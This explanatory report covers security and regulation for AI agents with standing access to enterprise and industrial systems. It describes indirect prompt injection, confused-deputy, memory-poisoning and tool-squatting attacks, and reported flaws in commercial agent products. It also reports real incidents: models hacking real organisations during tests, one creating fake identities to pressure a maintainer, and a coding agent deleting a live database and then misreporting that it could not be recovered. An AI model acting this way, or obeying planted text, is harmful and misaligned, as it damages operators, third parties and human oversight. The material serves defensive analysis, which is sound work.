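# AI agents with standing access to enterprise, planning and industrial systems: security, standards and regulation

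## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold standing access?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools connect it to other software, allowing it to search a database or create a purchase order, for example. An agent holds standing access when its permission to use a system lasts beyond one task or session. A company grants standing access if it gives an agent its own account in the finance system, valid until somebody cancels it. An employee who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot and asks for a summary does not, because this gives the chatbot no lasting permission.

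Standing access is useful because much office and engineering work consists of small, recurring steps across several programs, and an agent that had to wait for someone to log it in each morning would save little time. But the permission stays in force overnight, after the manager who granted it has changed jobs, and after the supplier has replaced the model.

A hypothetical water utility, for example, pumps drinking water from a treatment works to reservoirs around a town. Its pumps need regular overhauls, and a pump cannot run while it is being overhauled. The utility uses a maintenance-planning agent to find weeks when the remaining pumps can hold the pressure. The agent reads work orders, which record needed repairs, and runs a hydraulic simulation, which computes pressure and flow through the pipes for a given set of running pumps. It then files requests to take pumps out of service.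 A shift supervisor approves or refuses each request, and operators switch off the pump if the request is approved. The agent has no connection that would let it switch off anything itself.

### The parts of an agent, and one action followed through

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It adds that an agent has privileges to act on other systems. Memory here means notes that the software stores and feeds back to the model in later sessions.

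The agent's instructions and credentials matter most for access. Instructions are text in which the operator describes the agent's role and limits, while credentials are the keys or tokens that prove to another system which account is calling. An instruction never to request two pumps at once holds only as far as the model follows it. If the maintenance system refuses a second request from the agent's account while the first is still open, the limit holds whatever the model produces.

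Suppose the overhaul of pump 3 is due. A new work order is the trigger, the condition that starts the agent. The program around the model assembles a text containing the instructions, the goal, some notes from memory and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and fills in its inputs. In this case, the call is a search for open work orders on pump 3. The program, not the model, executes the call by attaching the agent's credential and sending the call to the maintenance system. The maintenance system checks that the account may read work orders and returns them. The program then adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

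The next tool call starts the simulation with pump 3 off for five days. In the simulation, pressure drops too low on the Tuesday, when a factory fills its tanks, so the model tries the following week, and the pressure holds. The model then calls the tool that files an outage request. The maintenance system checks the account's rights again and writes a record with the agent's account as its author.

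That last check confirms only that the account may file requests. A request can pass it even if the simulation ran on incorrect data or the goal did not come from the utility's planner.

Given the same problem, a chatbot would suggest a schedule, which a planner would have to judge and type in. A fixed automation script might copy every overdue overhaul into the first free week of the calendar each Monday, and would keep doing so until someone renamed a column and broke it. The agent decides during each run which records to read and how many simulations to try, so nobody can list its actions in advance. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) gives brittleness as the main risk of scripted bots, and lists hallucination, tool misuse, overreach and prompt injection as risks of LLM agents. Prompt injection is text that someone plants where an agent will read it, so that the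 agent treats it as an instruction. Under the paper's definition, an enterprise agent must combine a model's decisions with tool access and delegated authority, so a prompt that summarises a document does not qualify.

deVadoss also grades autonomy from L0 to L4. An L0 agent only observes and explains. At L1 it drafts and a person executes; at L2 it prepares an action and a person approves the submission. An L3 agent executes reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget, and an L4 agent runs high-impact workflows under continuous monitoring. The utility's agent straddles two grades, because it files requests unaided (L3) while the outage itself waits for the supervisor (L2).

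Standing access is separate from autonomy. An L0 agent with permanent permission to read every company contract can expose all of them without changing a record, while an L3 agent might hold a permission that expires after ten minutes.

### Four kinds of system, and the data that joins them

Enterprise software holds the records an organisation uses to buy, pay, hire and make repairs. Much of it consists of systems of record, which are databases the organisation treats as authoritative. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details in the finance system, the next payment goes to the new account. The utility's work orders are kept in this kind of software.

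Planning systems turn such records into decisions about time and resources, like which crew goes out on which day or which power station runs tomorrow afternoon. A plan has physical effects only through the people and other programs that act on it. At the utility, the planning system is the calendar of pump outages.

A simulation computes how a physical system would behave under conditions nobody has tried yet. A digital twin is a simulation kept up to date with data from the real system. The utility's hydraulic model becomes a digital twin once it takes in each morning's reservoir levels and the list of running pumps.

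Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines. An agent might have permission to read from OT or to send it commands, and these permissions differ greatly. Two tools from the electricity sector are examples of read access. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers aLLarMa, a language-model tool that lets control-room staff ask questions about alarms in plain English and returns structured summaries. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's alarm tool, which runs its AI model on the premises.

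These systems form a loop. Sensors on the utility's pumps send pressures and running hours to the digital twin. The agent uses the twin to choose a week and files a request in the enterprise software. Once the supervisor approves it, an operator stops the pump, and the sensors record the change in the network. The agent never controls OT directly, but its output helps decide which pumps run.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a similar case on an electricity grid. An AI assistant helps with incident triage and maintenance planning, drawing on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories. One corrupted source leads it to recommend an unsafe but plausible step, and a hurried operator accepts it. The step alters protection settings or assumptions about dispatch, and other tools then reuse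 the same wrong information. The scenario is hypothetical and doesn't show how often this happens, but the data flows it describes are all ordinary.

The underlying networks are often connected too. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security vendor Forescout, which found OT devices sharing network segments with other business equipment. A vendor's figure deserves some caution, but it counts against the assumption that industrial equipment is safely separated from the office network.

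### How widely organisations deploy such agents

Official surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada do not count agents with standing access. The closest evidence is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. At organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

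Most of that activity is some distance from physical operations. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the same survey, reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 5% in supply chain and inventory management, 5% in strategy and corporate finance, and 3% in manufacturing. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own, which fits the meaning used here. However, the figures for scaling don't show what permissions the agents hold or for how long.

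The sample also leans towards organisations that use AI. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use among American businesses at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. McKinsey's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole economy. Its ranking of functions is more reliable because official data show a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-using firms were least likely to apply AI of any kind in distribution, production and sourcing.

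Estimates of how many businesses use AI agents depend heavily on what surveys ask. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a UK government telephone survey of 3,500 businesses, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those users had adopted agentic AI, or roughly one business in a hundred. But the interviews took place from February to May 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with ten or more staff were using AI in June 2026, but its categories, which range from language models to robotics, don't include agents. In Statistics Canada's 2026 figures, 28.2% of AI-using businesses selected "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that combines agents and chatbots even though they are the two things that most need separating.

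Water utilities appear to be at an early stage of AI adoption. The American Water Works Association's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) summarises a late-2025 survey in which 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy to govern AI use. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of only 100 professionals, described AI adoption in asset management as "almost nonexistent". The hypothetical utility is therefore ahead of its industry. The available figure for industrial firms more broadly is vendor-sponsored and covers only security tools. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reported that 7.9% of respondents had deployed AI for several OT security functions.

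The five governments' agencies wrote that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The surveys show that the use of agents is growing rapidly at large companies, especially in IT, but they provide little information about agents in plants and control rooms, where mistakes would have the most serious consequences.

### Which rules bind and which only advise

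Documents about agents differ in how binding they are, and the types are easy to confuse. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope. Some technical standards come close to law because a regulator can penalise organisations that fail to meet them, as with the cyber security standards for the North American power grid. A certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, is optional, but an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it, and customers may insist on the certificate.

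Voluntary guidance, such as the document from the five governments' agencies, carries no penalty and leads to no certificate, although a contract or a later law can make it binding. Drafts have the least force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a set of overlays that each select security controls from a general catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system. In October 2026 the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals, so companies could prepare for them but not yet comply with them.

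"Super Intelligence" in that title comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their non-statutory documents. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*) and leaves legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). This report therefore uses "AI" except in titles and quotations.

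### Two senses of continuity

An organisation approves an agent based on evidence about one configuration. Continuity of assurance means keeping that evidence and approval valid as the agent's model, memory, tools and permissions change. Suppose the utility tests and approves its agent in January. The supplier updates the model in March, an engineer adds a tool for ordering spare parts in May, and the memory grows every week. The account keeps the same name and January's approval stays on file, even though the configuration that was tested is no longer the one in use.

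Continuity of service means keeping an essential function running when the agent that supports it fails, is stopped or is withdrawn. If the utility switches off its agent, pumps still wear out and someone still has to schedule each overhaul for a safe week. The working definitions of both terms are this reference's own.

The two can conflict. After the March update casts doubt on January's tests, the cautious course is to suspend the agent until someone repeats them, but that causes little disruption only if the planners can still do the work themselves. Even without agents, industrial operators have reason to doubt their manual fallbacks. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a survey of industrial cyber security by the training organisation SANS, in which 15% said they could run their plants by hand for longer than 48 hours.

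## How can an attacker use an agent's access?

An attacker can use an agent's access without stealing its credential. The program around the model attaches the credential to each tool call, so the attacker only has to influence the model, usually by prompt injection. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the planted text arrives in material the agent reads instead of coming from the agent's own user. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as possible carriers.

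### From a planted sentence to a tool call

Suppose the water utility lets pump suppliers submit service notes through a web form, and the maintenance system files each note with the matching work order. An attacker submits a note about pump 3. Most of it is ordinary, but one sentence is an instruction for any software reading the note to take pump 4 out of service in the same week.

The attacker's sentence has no effect until the overhaul of pump 3 falls due and the agent searches for open work orders. The model then receives the sentence in the same continuous input as the utility's own instructions. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, it produces an outage request for pump 4, without any component malfunctioning or anyone stealing a password. The request passes the maintenance system's check because the agent's account may file such requests.

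*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security. Attackers can trick any system that doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data. Database software can avoid this by taking commands and values through separate channels, so that a command entered as a customer name is treated only as a name. A language model takes instructions and data through the same channel, so a label such as "the following comes from a supplier" is just more text in the input. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over whatever tools return, which works most of the time but not always.

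The data also contains instructions that the agent should take into account. A work order might read "flush the line before restarting", which is grammatically no different from the attacker's sentence. The two differ in who wrote them and with what authority, which plain text doesn't reliably show.

Victims may not notice an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email directs the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user then receives a summary that looks complete. Most agent software logs tool calls, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. At the utility, the shift supervisor would see a well-formed request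 from an account that files such requests every week.

Standing access means the attacker doesn't need good timing. The utility's agent will process the note whenever the overhaul comes up, perhaps at night, and if the first note fails the attacker can submit another. Criminals have taken an interest: Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing injection tools aimed at agents. (They also run agents of their own to speed up ordinary break-ins, the subject of CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November.)

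### Borrowed rights and the procurement scenario

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights gets to act for them using the program's own rights. An attacker can do this with planted text or an open request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs directly, but the agent deletes them because the system checks the agent's permissions and not the insider's.

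Their longer example, published in May 2026, concerns procurement. An organisation lets an agent manage purchase approvals and vendor communication. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's excessive privileges. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

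The tool's low rating is part of the problem. The rating should depend on the agent's most powerful permission, here the right to approve payments, because the model reads the tool's output and can call everything the agent's account may use. Someone assessing a currency converter alone, for example, would reasonably conclude that it could do very little damage. If the organisation had let the agent prepare payments but kept approval for a different account, the same compromise would have produced only suspicious drafts.

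The finance system's logs correctly show that the procurement agent approved a payment. An investigator looking for an unknown account or a login from an unusual place would find neither, and the agencies expect this to delay detection. To be useful, the logs would also have to show what the agent had read just before the approval and on whose behalf it was acting.

The scenario is hypothetical. Its main ingredient, a broad permission that nobody reviews again, is a common result of granting standing access for convenience.

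### Memory, tools and neighbouring agents

An injection normally ends with the session, when the program discards the text it assembled, but an agent's memory can make it last longer. If the planted sentence leads the utility's agent to save a note that one supplier's outages need no simulation, the program will feed that note to the model in later sessions. The note then looks like the agent's own record, and deleting the original work order doesn't remove it. Since the agent's permissions also persist, one successful injection can affect every later run. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, one by poisoning memory.

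Attackers can also exploit an agent's tools because the agent selects them partly by reading their descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names identical or similar to those of legitimate tools, a practice called squatting. Some tools load new software packages while they run, so a tool that passed review may later execute different code.

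Standing access creates another weakness when a system checks permissions only at startup. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support tickets. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on authorisation decisions it stored at startup, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

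That last step depends on trust between agents. A message from a known agent arrives with a valid credential and in the expected format, so the receiving agent may not examine it as closely as it would an email from a stranger. If agent A fully trusts agent B, whoever controls B can influence A and anything that relies on A. Suppose the utility also had a purchasing agent that bought spare parts at the maintenance agent's request. The attacker's note could then cause a purchase, even though the purchasing agent never read it.

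### Flaws in products already on sale

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running enterprise agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a digest of findings by the security company Zenity Labs, describes how researchers got from one publicly accessible agent to all the others in the same account and region. A single injected prompt made the first agent reveal its temporary cloud credentials. The platform's default role gave those credentials read, write and delete access to every other AgentCore agent there. The researchers could download the agents' code, read private conversations, steal stored credentials and alter long-term memory to keep an agent hijacked. The attack could spread beyond the first agent because poor isolation let that agent reach its own credentials and the default permission was far too broad.

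Zenity Labs also found a flaw in Agentforce, the agent product of the business software company Salesforce. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an attacker could hide instructions in a public web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Salesforce software copies these enquiries straight into the customer database. When an agent later processed the record during normal work, the hidden text could make it look up company names, deal sizes and other fields, and send them out. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything. The attack also evaded a Salesforce safeguard meant to stop data leaking through outbound links.

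Zenity reported the flaw to Salesforce in June 2026 and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, leaving customers exposed for at least seven weeks after the report. According to Poireault, the fix closed the gap in the safeguard on links. That stops data from leaving by this route, but it doesn't help the model tell an enquiry from an instruction. Many useful business agents read records from outsiders, show links or images to users and can query sensitive data, and the Zenity researchers warn that any agent that does all three is at risk.

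*Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a single phishing link could also have led ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents to create malicious ones. An attacker who can create an agent doesn't need to hijack an existing one, and the new agent may last much longer than the employee's browser session.

These accounts come from researchers looking for flaws. They establish what an attacker could have reached, but they can't show how often anyone did.

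### How often attacks succeed

CAISI's January 2025 test is dated, but its design helps in interpreting later figures. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking software. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters planted text directing it to a harmful one. The attack counts as successful if the agent completes the harmful task.

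The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the same model, using some of the office tasks for development and others for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

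Dziemian and colleagues took their 2026 results from a public competition, which partly solves this problem because people kept inventing new attacks. The organisers included the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers and the UK institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

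Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called business tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents that wrote code (2.5%), which matters because standing access is usually through business tools. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model.

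Participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause, an advantage that real attackers seldom have, so Dziemian and colleagues call their percentages an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rate counts every exploratory try as a failure, so it may understate the risk from an attacker who finds a working text and reuses it. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, participants still found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked against this model succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others.

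Repeated attacks are a serious risk for an agent with standing access, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and a public web form might accept that many in an afternoon.

In practice, the attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer publishes its safety tests of the model. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 20 would almost certainly succeed at that rate. The measured success rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations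 and fail repeatedly in others. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. An agent's setting can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

Newer models resist injection better. In Gray Swan's tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), an attacker had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, averaged across scenarios, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (The 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a rate per attempt, so the two figures aren't comparable.) OpenAI's own automated attacker failed 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

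The improvement is large, but these tests resemble the one that produced the 11% in CAISI's experiment more than the one that produced the 81%. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks collected from competitions earlier in 2026, before Astra's release, and OpenAI uses the same kind of automated attacker in training. The tests don't measure how well Astra holds up against people who spend weeks attacking it specifically.

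### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Choosing a model that resists attacks is the easiest defence because it barely limits what the agent can do. It makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if one succeeds.

Filters look for suspicious content in incoming text or sensitive data in outgoing text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend them, but write that controls on input "can partially mitigate many common risks". Such controls may do even less against attackers who adapt, because according to Dziemian and colleagues, recent attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. The Salesforce safeguard on links was also a filter. Filters also make agents less useful. A filter that blocked everything phrased as an instruction would block many of the utility's work orders.

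An organisation can also require a person to approve important actions. OpenAI tested a policy under which the model must ask its user before steps such as purchases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of tests, while data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. The difference makes sense because a purchase is easy to recognise as important, while a leak can happen unnoticed during a routine lookup. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they are only indirect evidence about planted attacks. Approval takes staff time, and it works only if the approver can see more than the agent's summary. The utility's supervisor could check a request for pump 4 against the simulation, but wouldn't have time to do so if forty requests were waiting.

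Narrow permissions are more dependable. A maintenance system that refuses a second open outage request would stop the attacker's note about pump 4 from working even if the model followed it. But a planner would have to step in whenever two pumps really need to be out together. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work in AI security by importance, and permission frameworks for agents came third. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that would profit from such work.

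Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models is not enough, and call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next. The five governments' agencies similarly recommend separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". At the utility, one model could receive only the planner's request and list the steps: read the work order, run the simulation, and file a request for the pump named in the order. A second model, with no tools, would read the supplier's note and fill in a form with a pump number, a duration and a list of parts. Ordinary software would check the form and carry out the steps. The planted sentence could still lead the second model to enter a false number, so the software should compare the pump number with the original work order. But the sentence could not add a second outage request, because the plan has no step for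 one.

This is the strongest of the defences, but it takes away much of what makes an agent useful. A technician might write that pump 3 must stay on until someone repairs a valve elsewhere. The form has no field for that, and the plan can't change in response to it. Engineers can add fields and branches for cases they foresee, but an agent's main advantage over a script was that it could handle cases they didn't foresee. The utility would end up with something close to the old script, plus a model to read the notes, which may be acceptable for routine overhauls.

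## What happens when an agent oversteps without an attacker?

An agent can exceed its limits even when nobody has planted anything for it to read. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined such events as control incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. Those limits may define the task or preserve people's ability to oversee it.

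### What counts as a control incident

The limits can be explicit or implicit. The water utility might never have told its maintenance-planning agent not to email the factory that fills its tanks on Tuesdays, but an email asking the factory to wait until Thursday would still fall outside the agent's job. No operator could list every such action in advance, so a definition limited to written rules would miss many incidents. But people can disagree afterwards about what the operator had implied, and about what counts as "significant". The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

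They also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the utility's agent tried to approve its own outage request and the maintenance system refused, that would probably be a near-miss.

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built into the model. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After an injection, the utility needs to find the planted note, secure the web form and check what else the attacker submitted. After a control incident, it needs to work out why the model took the action and why nothing stopped it. The same model might also do the same thing at any other organisation that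 gives it a similar task.

At first, however, staff can't tell whether an attacker was involved. An unexpected outage request for pump 4 looks the same in the log whether or not a supplier's note prompted it. Someone has to read what the agent had read to find out, so the first hours of the response must suit both cases.

An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computer without instruction. But the agencies also give examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain, including unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the manipulation of physical actuators, the devices that open valves or move machinery. Four events at the utility show how the categories overlap.

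| Event at the utility | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a planted note and requests an outage of pump 4 | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| The agent finds a planner's password in a work order and uses it to approve its own request | Yes | Yes |
| The agent emails the factory and asks it to delay filling its tanks | Yes | Not necessarily |
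| The agent misreads a date and requests an outage in the wrong week | No, because it stayed within its limits | No |

The misread date could cause a worse water shortage than any of the other three events. The categories describe how an event came about and give little indication of how bad it was, so an organisation that watches only for control incidents will miss ordinary errors with serious effects.

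When the NSA (2026) announced the document on 20 October, it described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That wording would seem to cover a hijacked agent. It would exclude an agent that broke a rule without any real-world impact, although the document covers incidents that affect no external party. Companies that want to compare their incident counts should use the document's definition.

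### Agents that attacked real organisations during tests

In the summer before the guidance was issued, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

In the first case, two OpenAI models left a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published an account of how this happened. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face defended itself with the help of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its article, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, also covers the British case below. A post-mortem pointed to a lack of visibility into AI agents.

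In the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan puts the Hugging Face attack at the start of the summer's disclosures and argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the code that programs take from other people's projects. The British case fits that description, though the emphasis is unsurprising from the co-founder of a company that sells supply-chain security.

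Anthropic reported four incidents, all in cyber security tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude hacked real companies. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for further cases. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

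"Escape" is a slightly misleading word for these four cases, because the test environment was already open. The testers had asked for hacking, so the cases might look instructed, but the hacking was meant to stay within a simulation. An attack on a real company is outside that scope, whether or not the model recognised the difference.

The British case is harder to explain as agents misunderstanding their surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security challenge for agents 122 times across seven models. It deliberately made the test conditions permissive, with internet access on and filters against cyber misuse off, as Lagonsin (2026) describes in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. On 28 July the institute discovered that some agents had targeted real people and organisations. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions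 in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that the agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. The AI Security Institute found no resulting harm. It disclosed the incident in early August, and Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment of the transcripts.

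The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports on replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is discouraging for anyone writing an agent's instructions, because a model can be given the relevant fact, answer correctly about it, and still act against that answer. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

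In another case, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed the government's non-public information. Access can count as a control incident even if it causes no damage, as long as it was significant and nobody instructed the agent to do it.

Estimates of how common such events are vary widely. According to Johnson, many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's search suggests a much smaller number, but it covered only one developer's transcripts and relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. The rate in the British test was about 8% of runs, but that was for a single challenge under deliberately permissive conditions.

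These figures can't be used to predict how often a maintenance-planning agent will overstep. Unlike the test agents, it isn't given a hacking task, and the product the utility buys would normally have its safeguards on. But a business agent is deliberately connected to real systems, which the test agents were supposed to be kept away from.

### A deleted production database

The best-known case from ordinary business use dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his public posts at the time, the agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he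 recovered the records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot make changes.

Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to test a network's defences. It had permission to change the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in its instructions. Replit's main remedy was to enforce the limit in the system itself, so that a command run during development would no longer reach customers' live data. A customer who believed the agent's wrong statement about recovery might have given up on the data or overwritten it, which is a good reason not to let an agent assess the damage it has caused.

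### Preparing for an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they are aimed especially at models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. The document says only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, but the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

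A water utility can ignore some of the detail, such as the advice on stopping agents from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Much of the rest is useful with some adaptation.

Under the first practice, technical controls, the agencies recommend that operators give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The utility's agent has to reach the maintenance system, the simulation and the supplier's model, so its list might have three entries. If the agent then tried to email the factory or download a software package, the gateway would block the connection and alert someone.

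The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning an environment created for one job and then discarded. This suits a test laboratory better than a company whose agent has a permanent account and a growing memory. The utility could still start the agent's program in a clean environment each morning and carry over only the memory file, which a planner could read. It should also look for less obvious places where an agent could leave notes for itself or other agents, such as the free-text field of an outage request, if the purchasing agent reads those requests to order parts.

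Another recommendation is to design security controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Many companies have old permissions that cause no trouble because no employee knows about them or has reason to try them. An agent that is denied access may try other ways to finish its task, and one of them could rely on such a permission. The utility should therefore test what the agent's account can do, including things the agent has no reason to do.

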